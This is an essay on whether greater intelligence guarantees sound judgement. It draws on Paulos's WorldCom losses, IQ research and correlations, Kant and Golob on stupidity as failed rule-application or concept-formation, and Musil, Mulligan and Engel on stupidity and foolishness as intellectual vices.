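# Does Greater Intelligence Guarantee Sound Judgement? Stupidity as a Social and Moral Failing

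## The question and its terms: intelligence, rationality, judgement and wisdom

Both philosophers and psychologists ask whether intelligence guarantees sound judgement. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, note that psychologists and the lay public take a high score on an intelligence test as a mark of good thinking. Other thinkers have long opposed this view. Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century, and the novelist Robert Musil, the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer and the economic historian Carlo Cipolla in the twentieth, each described a failing they called stupidity and found it in people of normal or high ability. If they are right, stupidity is not the same as a lack of intelligence, and a cleverer person, committee or machine is not necessarily a better judge.

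The mathematician John Allen Paulos is a well-documented example of an intelligent person showing poor judgement. Paulos, a professor at Temple University in Philadelphia, had made his name with *Innumeracy*, a book on the consequences of people's weakness with numbers. He had concluded that share prices move at random and had stayed out of the market, since "trying to outsmart dice was a fool's errand" (quoted in Rosenheim, *The Folly of Bulls and Bears*). In early 2000 he put some unexpected money into WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose shares stood at $47. According to Institutional Investor's *new math*, the price fell to $5 over the next 18 months while Paulos kept buying on margin, with money borrowed from his broker. He persuaded family and friends to buy too, and e-mailed the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, offering to help write more persuasive press releases. He sold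 some months before the company collapsed, at a loss he would describe to Chang (2003), in *Crunching the Market's Numbers*, only as "substantial".

Investors call part of what Paulos was doing "averaging down". Someone who buys 100 shares at $47 and another 100 at $23 has paid an average of $35 a share, so the price needs to recover only to $35 for them to break even. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no reason to think that the price will recover, and Paulos, a mathematician, knew this. Maristed (2003), in *Crunched by the Market's Numbers*, quotes him on the "loose connection between my brain and my fingers", and in the Mail & Guardian's *How I didn't make my millions* (2003) he called the episode "frighteningly disjointed from my professional life". He also recognised confirmation bias as one of his mistakes. After buying, he looked for signs that the purchase had been brilliant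 and ignored the rest.

Staking savings and borrowed money on one company was a bad decision on the facts Paulos had, and he knew the reasons against it. Some of the loss was bad luck, because WorldCom's accounts were false and a private investor could hardly have known that. The story also comes from Paulos himself, in interviews about the book he wrote about it.

### The terms

People who do well at one mental test, such as defining words, completing a series of patterns or repeating strings of digits backwards, tend to do well at others, however little the tasks seem to have in common. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. John Carroll later re-examined more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found it in every one, as Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) recount in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold, and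 they call whatever the tests have in common general intelligence, or *g*. It accounts for about 40% of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and measurement error. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 researchers, describes intelligence as a "very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning quickly.

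Deary and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of this pattern is still a mystery. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, compare it to the decathlon, where athletes who excel in one event typically excel in the others. The points total therefore works as a measure of general athletic ability, though it doesn't cause the performance. Holden and Tanenbaum (2023), in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, think *g* is likewise a summary of overlapping abilities and not their cause. If *g* is a single cause, it might produce good judgement along with other abilities. If it is a summary, it goes with good judgement only so far as judging draws on the same abilities as the tests. For machines, intelligence means the ability to solve hard problems across many fields.

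Low intelligence, ignorance and error are easiest to tell apart through an example. Suppose three investors lose money on the same share. The first cannot understand what a share is, however patiently a friend explains. This is dumbness, or low intelligence, as the philosopher Golob uses the word in *A New Theory of Stupidity*. The second is quick enough but has never heard that the company is deep in debt, which is ignorance, a lack of information. The third means to buy 100 shares but types 1,000, which is an error, and most errors reveal little about the mind of the person who makes them. Alfred Binet, who with Théodore Simon made the first formal intelligence test, designed it to separate low intelligence from both ignorance and ordinary error. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, told examiners to treat every child as unable to read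 or write, so as to measure ability apart from schooling, and to pay less attention to ordinary mistakes than to "absurd errors", which he took as proof that a child lacked judgement.

Stanovich and West define two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the evidence. An investor who expects the price to rise because he badly wants it to fails at this. Instrumental rationality is choosing actions that serve one's goals. An investor who wants a safe pension but puts all his savings into one share fails at that, even if all his beliefs are true. Preferences that change with the wording of a choice are another instrumental failure, and the Mail & Guardian gives an example that fits Paulos's behaviour fairly well. If people are given £1,000 and offered either £500 more or a coin toss for £1,000 more or nothing, most take the £500. If they are given £2,000 and must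 either give back £500 or toss a coin to lose £1,000 or nothing, most toss the coin. Both choices are between a certain £1,500 and an even chance of £1,000 or £2,000, but people gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for a gain.

Judgement is the ability to see what a particular case requires and to decide accordingly. An investor without it can recite the rule against putting everything into one company but fail to notice that today's purchase breaks it. Kant held that stupidity, properly speaking, is this lack of judgement. Wisdom is good judgement on the hard questions of how to act and what to aim at, and it includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge. A wise investor might ask whether making more money is worth the worry, and admit to not knowing what the share price will be in a year.

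Writers disagree over the two remaining terms, foolishness and stupidity. Foolishness can mean bad practical choice, which Golob illustrates with Paulos, but other philosophers reserve the word for indifference to truth. Golob asks whether the opposite of stupidity is intelligence or wisdom. If it is intelligence, then stupidity is just dumbness, and Paulos cannot have shown any.

### What "guarantees" could mean

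Taken strictly, the claim is that intelligence logically entails good judgement, as being a triangle entails having three sides. Binet came close to this view when he called judgement the fundamental faculty in intelligence and thought that the other faculties mattered little beside it. One real counterexample would refute the claim, and Paulos, who kept buying WorldCom stock as its price fell, looks like one. Nobody has published his IQ, but a career in mathematics is fair evidence of a high one. A defender could reply that anyone who invests that way is not truly intelligent, but this preserves the entailment by changing the meaning of "intelligent". It leaves open whether the ability that IQ tests measure, which Paulos presumably has plenty of, brings good judgement.

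A looser claim is that intelligence strongly predicts good judgement, in the way that height predicts weight. A single exception like Paulos no more refutes this than one thin tall man refutes the link between height and weight. The claim depends on how common such exceptions are. Gottfredson has this kind of claim in mind when writing that a high IQ "no more guarantees success than a low IQ guarantees failure", while insisting that the odds greatly favour those with higher scores.

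Or the claim may be that enough intelligence would eventually produce good judgement, even if human levels do not. On this view, a mind considerably more intelligent than Paulos's would have noticed its mistake in time. The idea matters most for machines, whose abilities need not stop where human ones do. But the same excuse could be made for any failure at any level of ability, so the claim needs other support, such as an account of how greater ability would help a mind correct its misuse of that ability, or evidence that serious misjudgements become rare towards the top of the scale.

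### The argument for the guarantee

The reasoning behind all these versions is roughly the same:

1. Sound judgement consists in doing certain mental tasks well.
2. Intelligence is the ability to do those tasks.
3. Those who have the ability use it when it matters.
4. So the more intelligent judge better.

Judging seems to consist entirely of tasks that a person can do well or badly. An investor deciding whether to buy more WorldCom shares, for example, has to work out what might happen to the company, how likely each outcome is and how much he can afford to lose. Critics reply that judgement also depends on what a person cares about, because someone could do all these tasks well in pursuit of an aim that is worthless or that ruins other people.

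The positive manifold supports the claim that intelligence is the ability to do those tasks. Stanovich and West reject the claim but explain its appeal. Researchers rarely find a mental process that is independent of *g*, and critics of IQ tests tend to complain that the tests omit empathy or social skill, which leaves the impression that they cover all of thinking. Further support comes from Deary and colleagues, who cite correlations as high as 0.8 between test scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16, and moderate ones with performance at work, somewhat higher in complex jobs. Gottfredson explains such results by noting that virtually everything people do takes some reasoning and decision-making, and that a high IQ is a greater advantage in more novel or ambiguous situations. But exam marks do not measure judgement, and success in a job depends only partly on it. Psychologists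 also object that the tests omit a part of thinking itself. Stanovich (2009) argues in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* that an IQ test shows how well people can hold beliefs in mind and manipulate them, but not whether they form beliefs sensibly when they encounter evidence, or whether their goals are rational. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence.

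The assumption that people use their ability when it matters is open to the objection that they leave it idle or apply it to the wrong task, even when they have every reason to look for a costly mistake. Paulos is an example. According to the Wall Street Journal's *He Figured the Odds, And They Still Beat Him*, he filtered out bad news about the company. On the day of his first margin call, when the broker demands more cash to cover a loan, he came across the phrase "staying in the game" in a bookshop and took it as confirmation. Many psychologists would attribute such mistakes to how people use their ability. Golob quotes the editor of a collection on why smart people do stupid things, who reports that most of its contributors treat stupidity as a failure to make the best use of one's abilities.

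Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the more intelligent of two people judges better, and that person may still judge badly.

### What a correlation coefficient means

Most of the evidence on whether able people judge better is reported as a correlation coefficient, *r*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Macmillan's *The Meaning of Correlation* gives the standard warning that correlation is not causation. The square of *r* is the share of the differences in one score that the other accounts for. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, an *r* of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

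These correlations mean little to most people, and Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, recommend converting them into probabilities. The relevant probability here is the chance that the more intelligent of two people picked at random is also the better judge. If scores for intelligence and judgement jointly follow a normal distribution, this chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians.

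| *r* | Share of differences accounted for | How often the more intelligent of two people judges better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

How useful a correlation is depends on its purpose. A test that correlates with job performance at 0.5 is useful to employers. *Four Interpretations of a Correlation Coefficient*, from SIOP, the American society for industrial psychology, shows that an applicant in the top quarter on such a test has a 48% chance of being in the top quarter at the job, against 7% for an applicant in the bottom quarter. The same correlation is nearly useless for predicting how one person with a middling score will perform. Gardner and Neufeld's *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual* found that for the middle 80% of the population, prediction improves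 relatively little as *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Small correlations can still matter across millions of people. Childhood test scores correlate with later mortality at only about 0.15 to 0.2, but Deary and colleagues estimate that 15 extra IQ points typically go with a 20 to 25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades.

Correlations with intelligence are also usually lower in a group selected for ability, such as graduate students, than in the whole population. Members of such a group differ less in intelligence, and, as Gottfredson points out, other influences on performance then matter relatively more.

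Correlations also show how intelligence can improve decisions yet only weakly guarantee good ones. Suppose, plausibly, that intelligence improves decisions only through skill at the tasks that judging involves, and that people use this skill only some of the time. In hypothetical figures, intelligence might correlate with the skill at 0.7, and the skill with the quality of actual decisions at 0.5. In a simple chain the coefficients multiply, so intelligence would correlate with good decisions at 0.35. The more intelligent of two people would then decide better about 61 times in 100.

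## Stupidity as a failure to apply or form concepts: Kant and Golob

People who know the rules of their profession can still fail to see when a rule applies. In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant identified stupidity with this failure (A133/B172). In his account, the understanding supplies rules, and a concept is a kind of rule. As Dubouclez explains in *Le stupide et l'obtus*, the concept of a body is a rule for looking for extension, impenetrability and shape in the things we meet. Judgement is the separate ability to decide whether a particular thing falls under a given rule. A lack of judgement "is just what is ordinarily called stupidity", Kant wrote in a footnote, adding that it has no remedy. The defect is serious in his view of the mind because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment*, he made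 judgement the central faculty, the one that brings together what the others contribute.

Kant argues that rules can't replace judgement, because applying any rule takes judgement, and a further rule for applying it would have to be applied too. Suppose a medical student learns to give antibiotics to children with bacterial pneumonia. To use the rule, she has to recognise that the coughing child in front of her has bacterial pneumonia. Her teacher can offer a second rule, to suspect pneumonia when a child has a fever and is breathing fast. Now she has to decide whether this child, who is frightened and has been crying, is breathing fast in the relevant sense. Any further rule would leave her with the same kind of problem, so at some point she must see that the case fits without relying on another rule. Kant concluded that judgement is a "peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot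 be taught". He called it mother-wit, and thought that no school could make up for its absence.

A physician, a judge or a statesman may therefore know many excellent rules, well enough to teach them, and still stumble in applying them. Pakalski (2023), in *Kanta odpowiedź na pytanie*, quotes a later essay in which Kant describes doctors and lawyers who did well in their studies but do not know what to do when asked for advice. The failing comes in degrees, and some people have so little judgement that nobody can employ them for anything. Kant also mentions scholars such as Pico della Mirandola, who carried whole libraries in their heads but perhaps lacked the judgement to pick out what was useful. According to a former student, Kant admired his friend Jensch, a criminal lawyer, for finding the few decisive circumstances among the thousands in a case, and admitted that he would have struggled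 to do the same.

Kant also thought that a person could be slow without being stupid. Golob quotes Kant's remark that a simpleton "cannot grasp much through his understanding" but is not stupid for that reason. Kant did not call people stupid for falling for alchemists and lottery agents either, and Golob puts Paulos's gambling on WorldCom in the same category.

Kant challenges the second premise of the argument for the guarantee, that intelligence is the ability to do the tasks that judging involves. If he is right, one of those tasks, applying rules, takes a separate talent. The regress shows only that applying rules takes some ability beyond knowing further rules. It does not show that people differ much in that ability, or that clever people have no more of it than others. For that, Kant relied on his experience of learned men, whose poor judgement he said was "not unusual" to meet. A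 defender of the guarantee could add that intelligence tests measure some of this talent, since completing a series of patterns requires finding a rule and applying it to a new case. But the candidate, unlike someone dealing with a sick child, knows that there is a rule to find and has only a handful of features to consider.

The regress may also stop sooner than Kant suggests. Golob asks whether simpler rules could replace abstract ones. The teacher might tell her student to count the child's breaths and act if there are more than, say, 40 a minute, and almost anyone can count. Such rules reduce the judgement a job requires but do not remove it, because somebody has to choose the number and somebody has to notice when the count is misleading for a particular child.

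### Bouvard and Pécuchet, and whether practice helps

Gustave Flaubert's novel *Bouvard and Pécuchet* is about two Parisian copy-clerks who move to the country and try to farm from books. Golob reads it as a satire on understanding without judgement. To forecast the weather, the two men study a scientific classification of clouds, but the clouds change shape before they can find the right names. They try a Dutch method of drying wheat in heaps, and when the damp stacks catch fire by themselves, the clerks suspect arson. Pécuchet follows his manual on raising melons, except that he plants several varieties together, beside the tomatoes, and the crop is inedible. After another disaster with fruit trees, he asks, "Where, then, is the rule?" Not every failure is the clerks' fault, since the authorities also contradict one another.

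They might need practice. Kant allowed for this, since he thought a physician could make mistakes either because he lacks the natural talent or because he has not had enough training through examples and real cases. Dubouclez goes further and argues that the talent Kant had in mind is common, but that people must exercise it before they can use it. In his late *Anthropology*, Kant calls the development of this talent maturity and says that this kind of understanding comes with age. On this reading, the incurable person is someone who still cannot use a rule after others have explained it repeatedly. There are probably far fewer such people than the footnote suggests. Kant's method of moral education, as Merritt describes it in *Kant on Enlightened Moral Pedagogy*, consists of training in judgement, which would be pointless if judgement could not improve.

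Kant thought that people without the talent for judgement could still get by with examples, which he compared to a go-cart, the frame that supports a child learning to walk. They can never do without this support, but a poor judge who has studied plenty of cases may cope with new ones that resemble them. But an example rarely matches a rule completely, and people who rely on examples come to use rules as formulas. Dubouclez sees this as a second kind of stupidity, obtuseness, which grows as the first shrinks. A doctor who sticks to familiar cases handles them well but loses sight of what else the rule covers. Kant used the go-cart again in his 1784 essay on enlightenment, to describe how guardians keep people too timid to think for themselves.

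Practice does not always improve judgement, either. Bouvard and Pécuchet get plenty of practice, but after each failure they find an excuse or buy another book. To learn from a burnt haystack, a farmer has to recognise what kind of mistake caused the fire, which already takes some judgement.

Kant's claim that the failing is incurable is also hard to test. If a poor judge improves with practice, Kant can say that the talent was there all along, and if the judge doesn't improve, that it was missing. A teacher can't tell in advance which is true. Dubouclez recounts a story Kant himself had told that illustrates the danger of writing off a pupil. A school sent Christopher Clavius away as incapable because of his poor literary work. Clavius later came across mathematics by chance and became so eminent that his old teachers looked like blockheads beside him.

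### Golob's definition

Kant later distinguished between deciding whether a case falls under a given rule and finding a concept that fits a given case. His account of stupidity concerns the first, whereas Golob proposes that stupidity is a failure of the second. Kant's physician has good concepts and misapplies them, while the stupid person in Golob's account lacks a good concept to apply.

The definition always refers to a particular goal and a particular concept. A person or group is stupid with respect to the two if and only if both of these conditions hold:

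1. By using the concept to pursue the goal, they undermine their own pursuit of it. Golob calls this self-hampering.
2. They use it because they have nothing better to hand. Either they possess no other concept that could do the same explanatory work without undermining the goal, or they possess one but have only limited access to it in their thinking.

The first condition is about effects. Weakness of will also meets it, as when someone who wants to get fit never goes running. The condition therefore cannot define stupidity on its own. It also doesn't require false beliefs. Golob imagines a general whose only relevant concept is "battle" and who keeps observing that the battle is a battle, which is true but doesn't help to win it.

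The second condition is about causes, and it separates stupidity from other kinds of error. Someone who skims an e-mail impatiently and turns up at the wrong place has made an error, but knows what a meeting place is. Paulos was foolish in the practical sense, but Golob would not call him stupid if the cause was stubbornness. The same distinction applies to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. He may have misjudged Hitler out of vanity or a deep pacifism, or he may have lacked an adequate concept of fascism and taken Hitler for an ordinary right-wing nationalist. Only the second would be stupidity. The two kinds of cause can also occur together, since a vain man is less likely to rethink his concepts.

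Golob's main example is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front from December 1915 to the end of the First World War, including at the Somme and Passchendaele. Another general, Ian Hamilton, supposedly remarked that Haig thought of the front as "mobile operations at the halt". Haig had trained for cavalry warfare, and on this account he understood the trenches as a cavalry campaign in which nothing was moving. He badly wanted to win and had many accurate concepts for describing his men, but he lacked one that made sense of the fighting. He instead relied on the concept he knew, which hampered him.

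Historians have long disagreed about Haig, and Golob claims only that Haig's conduct was stupid if Hamilton's remark is accurate. Golob's *Why some of the smartest people can be so very stupid* (2021), an essay for general readers, is less careful, presenting the cavalry thinking as a fact about the British high command and crediting the remark to one of Haig's subordinates. The example explains the definition well, but it is therefore weak evidence that intelligent commanders fail in this way.

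### Five politicians

Golob uses invented cases to show where the boundaries of stupidity lie. He asks readers to assume that the right way to reduce the social damage of drug addiction is the philosopher Hanna Pickard's approach, which treats addicts as responsible for what they do but does not blame them for it. He then describes five politicians who all talk about addiction in terms of blame.

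| Politician | Main aim | Relation to the idea of responsibility without blame | Golob's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | Re-election | Understands and believes it, but blames addicts in public because this wins votes | Not stupid but cynical |
| Bob | Re-election | Understands it and often thinks about it, but unconscious bias makes him believe that blame works better | Not stupid but biased |
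| Chloe | Reducing the harm of addiction | Could explain it fluently, but because of her religious convictions never thinks in those terms | Not stupid, but acts as if she were |
| Doug | Reducing the harm of addiction | Has a weak grasp of it and can think in those terms only with effort | Stupid to some degree |
| Emma | Reducing the harm of addiction | Does not have the concept, because she has no idea of responsibility without blame | Stupid |

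All five say false things about addiction, and all except Abe believe false things, so false belief cannot be what makes Doug and Emma stupid. Unlike the others, they lack a usable concept. Bob meets neither condition for stupidity, since he has the right concept and blaming addicts helps him get re-elected. Even if he cared about addiction, he would not be stupid, because he would still have the concept and so would not meet the second condition.

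The distinction between Chloe and Doug is harder to maintain. If Chloe never thinks of a concept, she seems to have limited access to it, which is supposed to count as stupidity. Golob replies that she could explain the concept fluently if asked, whereas Doug could not. But fluency fades without use, and after enough years of thinking about addicts only in terms of shame, Chloe would presumably be in Doug's position.

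Stupidity of this kind is also hard to distinguish from ignorance. Emma may never have come across Pickard's idea, and might need only a good explanation. Haig's case seems different, because more information would not have been enough. An investor who learns that a company is deep in debt can use that fact at once, but a general who sees the trenches as a stalled cavalry campaign could hear every report from the front and interpret each one that way.

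### Successful cynics, modest aims and bias

Because the definition refers to the agent's own goals, a cynic who succeeds is not stupid. Golob's example is the phrase "welfare queens", an American caricature of women who supposedly live well on benefits. A politician who uses it only to win elections, and wins them, has chosen an effective tool. One who also sincerely wants to improve the welfare system is stupid with respect to that goal, though not with respect to winning. Village elders who explain illness by witchcraft are stupid if they want fewer people to fall ill, but not if they want to deflect questions about their own leadership.

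These verdicts are defensible, since there are better words than "stupid" for a clever demagogue. They also mean that the account covers only the choice of means. Golob leaves open whether someone could be stupid in their choice of ends, because philosophers have found it difficult to show that any ends are rationally required. But good judgement includes knowing what to aim at, so a person could be free of stupidity in this sense and still judge badly.

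A second consequence is that people can escape stupidity by lowering their aims. Golob imagines two physicists in a new field for which nobody yet has adequate concepts. Jo hopes to make a little progress that others can build on, while Tom expects to grasp the fundamental nature of the phenomenon. On Golob's account, only Tom is stupid. This seems unfair to ambitious people, but Golob replies that a person can be both brave and stupid, and that people we admire for attempting the impossible often have some other aim. A resistance fighter, for example, may fight on as a symbolic act.

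By Golob's definition, Aristotle's physics was also stupid if he was trying to do what modern physicists do. Golob suggests that Aristotle may have had different or humbler aims, but is also willing to call his physics stupid without blaming him, since nobody in his position could have developed the concepts of modern physics. Haig has less of an excuse, because some of his contemporaries, such as the German officer Rohr, found better ways to think about trench warfare. Golob adds that today's science is almost certainly still stupid in places. This is consistent, but calling people stupid for lacking a concept that nobody had yet invented is far from the word's ordinary use.

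In excluding bias, Golob also departs from the many psychologists who use "stupidity" for any failure to make good use of one's abilities. Golob argues that different failings need different remedies, so a word that covers them all is imprecise. The distinction is hard to keep to in practice, even for Golob, whose 2021 essay uses Arthur Conan Doyle as an example of how intelligence can assist stupidity. When the illusionist Harry Houdini showed him the tricks behind seances, Conan Doyle, a devout believer, invented an elaborate theory of why genuine mediums would look like frauds. But Conan Doyle, who created Sherlock Holmes, certainly had the concept of a fraud, so by the 2019 definition he resembles Bob or Chloe more than Emma.

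### What this does to the argument

Like Kant, Golob denies the second premise, but for a different reason. Judging includes finding a suitable concept, and Golob holds that intelligence is not enough for this, since it may also take something like imagination. Many officers who shared Haig's outlook were highly intelligent, and Golob thinks a cleverer general with the same training would have made little difference. The third premise, that people use their ability when it matters, is true of a Haig who works as hard as he can, but not of Chloe, who could think about addiction in the right terms and never does.

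Even one intelligent commander who failed in this way would refute the strict version of the guarantee. Intelligence could still strongly predict good judgement, because neither Kant nor Golob measured how often able people fail. Gottfredson's view that a high IQ helps most in novel situations suggests that more intelligent officers would have been more likely to notice how new the trenches were. Aristotle is a difficult case for the hope that enough intelligence would eventually suffice. He was highly able, but modern physics also depended on observations and instruments that did not exist in his time. A much greater mind might have needed fewer of them, but would very likely still have needed some.

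### Why stupidity attracts people, and what to do about it

Few people would choose to be dumb, but stupidity in Golob's sense often comes with things that people value. Armies want officers to identify with the traditions of their service, and this loyalty makes officers reluctant to give up the concepts that go with those traditions. Most stupid ideas also sound plausible at first, and Golob notes that it may take time to show what is wrong with them. In politics they can be an advantage. Golob argues in the later essay that a stupid slogan appeals to voters who see the world in the same way, so elections may reward politicians for the limits of their thinking.

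New concepts can have the same appeal as old ones. Golob cites the philosopher Joseph Heath's complaint that Canadian activists and journalists had begun to treat problems of immigration and ethnicity as problems of race, following American debates, and were harming their own cause. Golob does not say whether Heath is right. If he is, intelligent people adopted a worse concept because it seemed progressive. At first this would be only an error, since they still had the old concepts. But if social pressure discouraged people from using the old terms, they would gradually lose fluency in them, and the error would become stupidity across a whole population.

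Golob places stupidity mainly in traditions and only secondarily in individuals, because most people inherit most of their concepts from the society around them. Pascal Engel, by contrast, treats it as an intellectual vice in the person. Golob compares a tradition full of unsuitable concepts to a reservoir of disease that can infect anyone who trains in it, and he calls his view close to a "public health" approach. If Haig had merely been lazy, the army could have replaced him with someone more energetic, but if every officer learned to think like a cavalryman, the army had to change its training by introducing a new way of understanding the war and giving officers reasons to take pride in it. Blame has little place in this approach. Unlike Kant, Golob sees no reason in principle why stupidity should be incurable, though inventing concepts and persuading people to adopt them is slow.

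Golob says only "close to" public health because that field depends on statistics, and it is not obvious that anyone could measure how badly a concept fits its purpose. This gap is serious because without a measure, reformers cannot easily tell whether a new set of concepts is an improvement, and if Heath is right about Canada, well-meaning people can spread a worse one. Kant's regress also applies to whatever they teach. An army can give its officers a better concept of trench warfare, but each officer still has to recognise the situations it fits, which takes practice as well as instruction.

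## Stupidity in intelligent people as an intellectual vice: Musil, Mulligan and Engel

Golob objects to treating stupidity as a vice, since most people inherit their inadequate concepts. Other writers place the fault in the person, particularly in what the person feels and cares about. Robert Musil, the Austrian author of the unfinished novel *The Man Without Qualities*, did so in a lecture on stupidity. He had trained in engineering, philosophy, psychology and mathematics before turning to fiction. According to Grill's *Musil's «On Stupidity»* (2013), the Prussian Academy of Arts rejected him in 1931, allegedly for being "too intelligent to be a true creative writer".

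Musil gave the lecture, titled *Sobre l'estupidesa* in its Catalan translation, in Vienna on 11 March 1937, almost exactly a year before Germany annexed Austria. The Austrian Werkbund, an association of designers and manufacturers, had invited him, and he repeated the lecture six days later. Speaking in public was already risky, and Musil had remarked that the success of a talk he gave in 1934 was mainly that he had spoken at all. He attacked no politician by name in the lecture, but his audience could hardly have missed the remark about men who come to power and have others call them wise, noble and chosen by God.

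Musil began with a paradox. Anyone who speaks about stupidity assumes that he is not stupid himself, and so shows that he thinks himself clever, which people generally take as a sign of stupidity. This is not a strict contradiction, because a person who says he is clever may be right. Musil wanted to know why claiming to be clever sounds stupid, and suggested that the weak had once been wise to hide their cleverness from stronger people, who might feel threatened by it. He saw traces of this in how servants behave with masters, soldiers with officers and children with parents. The philosopher Pascal Engel retells a story of Daniel Dennett's in which a man also gains by hiding his cleverness. Villagers laugh at the local idiot because, whenever they offer him a choice between a nickel and a dime, he takes the nickel, which is worth less. When someone asks him why, he replies that they would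 stop offering if he took the dime.

Musil admitted that he did not know what stupidity was. He could only examine how people use the word, and he compared this to chasing a white butterfly. Other butterflies cross its path, and soon the pursuer cannot tell whether he is still following the same one.

### Honest and intelligent stupidity

Musil drew one firm distinction, between honest stupidity and a more dangerous kind found in able people. Honest stupidity is slowness, which other writers on the subject call dumbness. It shows in a small vocabulary, a preference for familiar things and a reluctance to reconsider. Musil took an example from a psychiatry textbook, in which a housemaid thought it a bad joke that a bank would pay interest on her savings. She reasoned that nobody would be stupid enough to look after her money and pay her as well. Musil was fond of such people. He found poetry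 in their answers to word-association tests, such as the answer that winter "consists of snow", and Grill quotes a note in which he wrote of "the idiot who answers like I do".

Intelligent stupidity, by contrast, is less a lack of intelligence than a failure of it. It occurs when people attempt things beyond their reach, and when their understanding is too weak to control their one-sided feelings. Musil located the fault in this mismatch, and did not think there were normal feelings from which stupid people depart. He called intelligent stupidity a disease of education that could affect even the highest minds.

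Musil's clearest example of feeling overpowering thought is panic. A terrified person does many useless things instead of the one thing the situation requires, like an insect that bumps against the closed half of a window until it happens upon the open half. Musil thought there could also be panics of rage, greed, tenderness and even courage. But panic suspends the intellect for a time, whereas in intelligent stupidity the intellect keeps working. He wrote that truth has only one dress while stupidity can wear all of truth's clothes, so there is hardly an important idea that stupidity cannot use.

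Suppose a scholar who loathes a rival reads each of the rival's papers closely and finds a real but minor flaw in every one. Each criticism is correct, and a duller reader would have missed most of them. But the scholar is wrong to conclude that the work is worthless, because hatred determined which features of the papers the scholar attended to. This is a problem for the third premise of the argument for the guarantee, that people use their ability when it matters, because the scholar uses a great deal of ability in the service of a dislike.

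A defender of the guarantee could answer that if the intellect is merely too weak for the feelings, a stronger intellect would solve the problem. Musil's account gives one reason to doubt this, since abler people may attempt harder things and so remain just as far out of their depth, but he offered no evidence that they do. He also conceded that he had no sure sign of the failing. Without one, people can easily call any clever opponent stupid, and Musil himself had observed that they shout "stupid!" when they sense something is wrong but cannot say what.

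Musil proposed example, criticism and, above all, modesty as remedies. He wanted people to do as well as they could while remembering how wrong they might be, since refusing to judge whatever they knew too little about would paralyse them. Scientists also judge too early, but they have learned to keep their errors within known limits and to correct them, and Musil wanted people to do the same elsewhere.

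### Saying "we" instead of "I"

Musil noticed that good manners stop people from praising themselves, but not from praising the party, nation, sect or artistic movement they speak for. Someone who would be ashamed to say "I am brave, noble and invincible" will happily say it of "us". He suspected that nations and political movements became less restrained as individuals became more so, as if to compensate. He counted this as stupidity because it came from the same disturbance of feeling. He also thought modern life was so obscure and complicated that individuals' occasional stupidity could easily become a lasting stupidity of the whole community.

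Musil warned against treating a society as one large mind, and the lecture contains little evidence about groups. His notes from 1933, translated into English in *Literature and Politics* (Musil and Amann, 2023), are more specific. Within weeks of the Nazis taking power, millions of Germans had lost freedoms they had sworn to die for, and "hardly lifted a finger". Many of the same people had been brave in the First World War, so Musil could not explain their conduct as simple cowardice. He concluded that people are less independent than they think, and tough only as part of a group.

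Musil was himself an example of stupidity in an intelligent person. In September 1914 he published an essay celebrating the outbreak of war, with none of his usual irony. Seven years later he recalled the "intoxicating feeling" of having something in common with every German, and in a late notebook he wrote that the war had come over him like a sickness. His intelligence did not protect him from the enthusiasm of 1914, though it may have helped him understand it afterwards. His case alone cannot show whether intelligent people were less likely than others to be carried away.

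The sociologist Bo Isenberg gives this part of Musil's thought the most weight. In *A modern calamity*, Isenberg (2018) uses the term "functional stupidity" for the way people put their minds at the service of the party, the race or the nation. The term is confusing because Musil uses "functional" in his lecture for occasional stupidity, and management researchers apply the same term to firms. Isenberg's reading also makes Musil sound closer to Bonhoeffer, who gave political power a much larger role in making people stupid.

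### Foolishness as indifference to knowledge

The philosopher Kevin Mulligan, who has written about Musil, separates stupidity from foolishness. He treats stupidity as the opposite of intelligence. People show it when they cannot do sums in their heads, stumble in their native language or fail to spot an opportunity. It is no more a vice than poor eyesight is. Foolishness is a vice, because the fool fails to recognise the value of knowing things or is indifferent to it.

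Two journalists who publish the same false quotation illustrate the difference. One checked it against a book and misread the page. The other liked how it sounded and never wondered whether anyone had said it. The first made a mistake, and if she often misreads pages, she may be stupid in Mulligan's sense. Only the second is foolish, and he would be foolish even if the quotation were genuine.

Musil's intelligently stupid person lacks balance among feelings, whereas Mulligan's fool lacks concern for the truth. A scholar who hates a rival may have the first fault without the second, caring passionately about the truth but unable to see it because of the hatred.

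Engel, in *L'avenir du crétinisme* (2014), connects Mulligan's idea with the French moralists of the seventeenth century. Nicolas Malebranche wrote that the stupid man and the wit are equally closed to truth, but that the stupid man respects it while the wit despises it. The wit has plenty of intelligence and uses it to shine. Jean de La Bruyère added that foolishness is in the fool, meaning that it belongs to a whole character. Engel contrasts this with the view common among psychologists that stupidity belongs to particular acts, and that everyone commits some. The psychologist Paolo Legrenzi gives the example of Bill Clinton, a highly intelligent president who underestimated the risks of his affair with Monica Lewinsky and put an immediate temptation ahead of his long-term interests. On the psychologists' view, Clinton did something stupid, but the affair alone does not show whether he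 was a fool in the moralists' sense, which depends on how much he valued truth.

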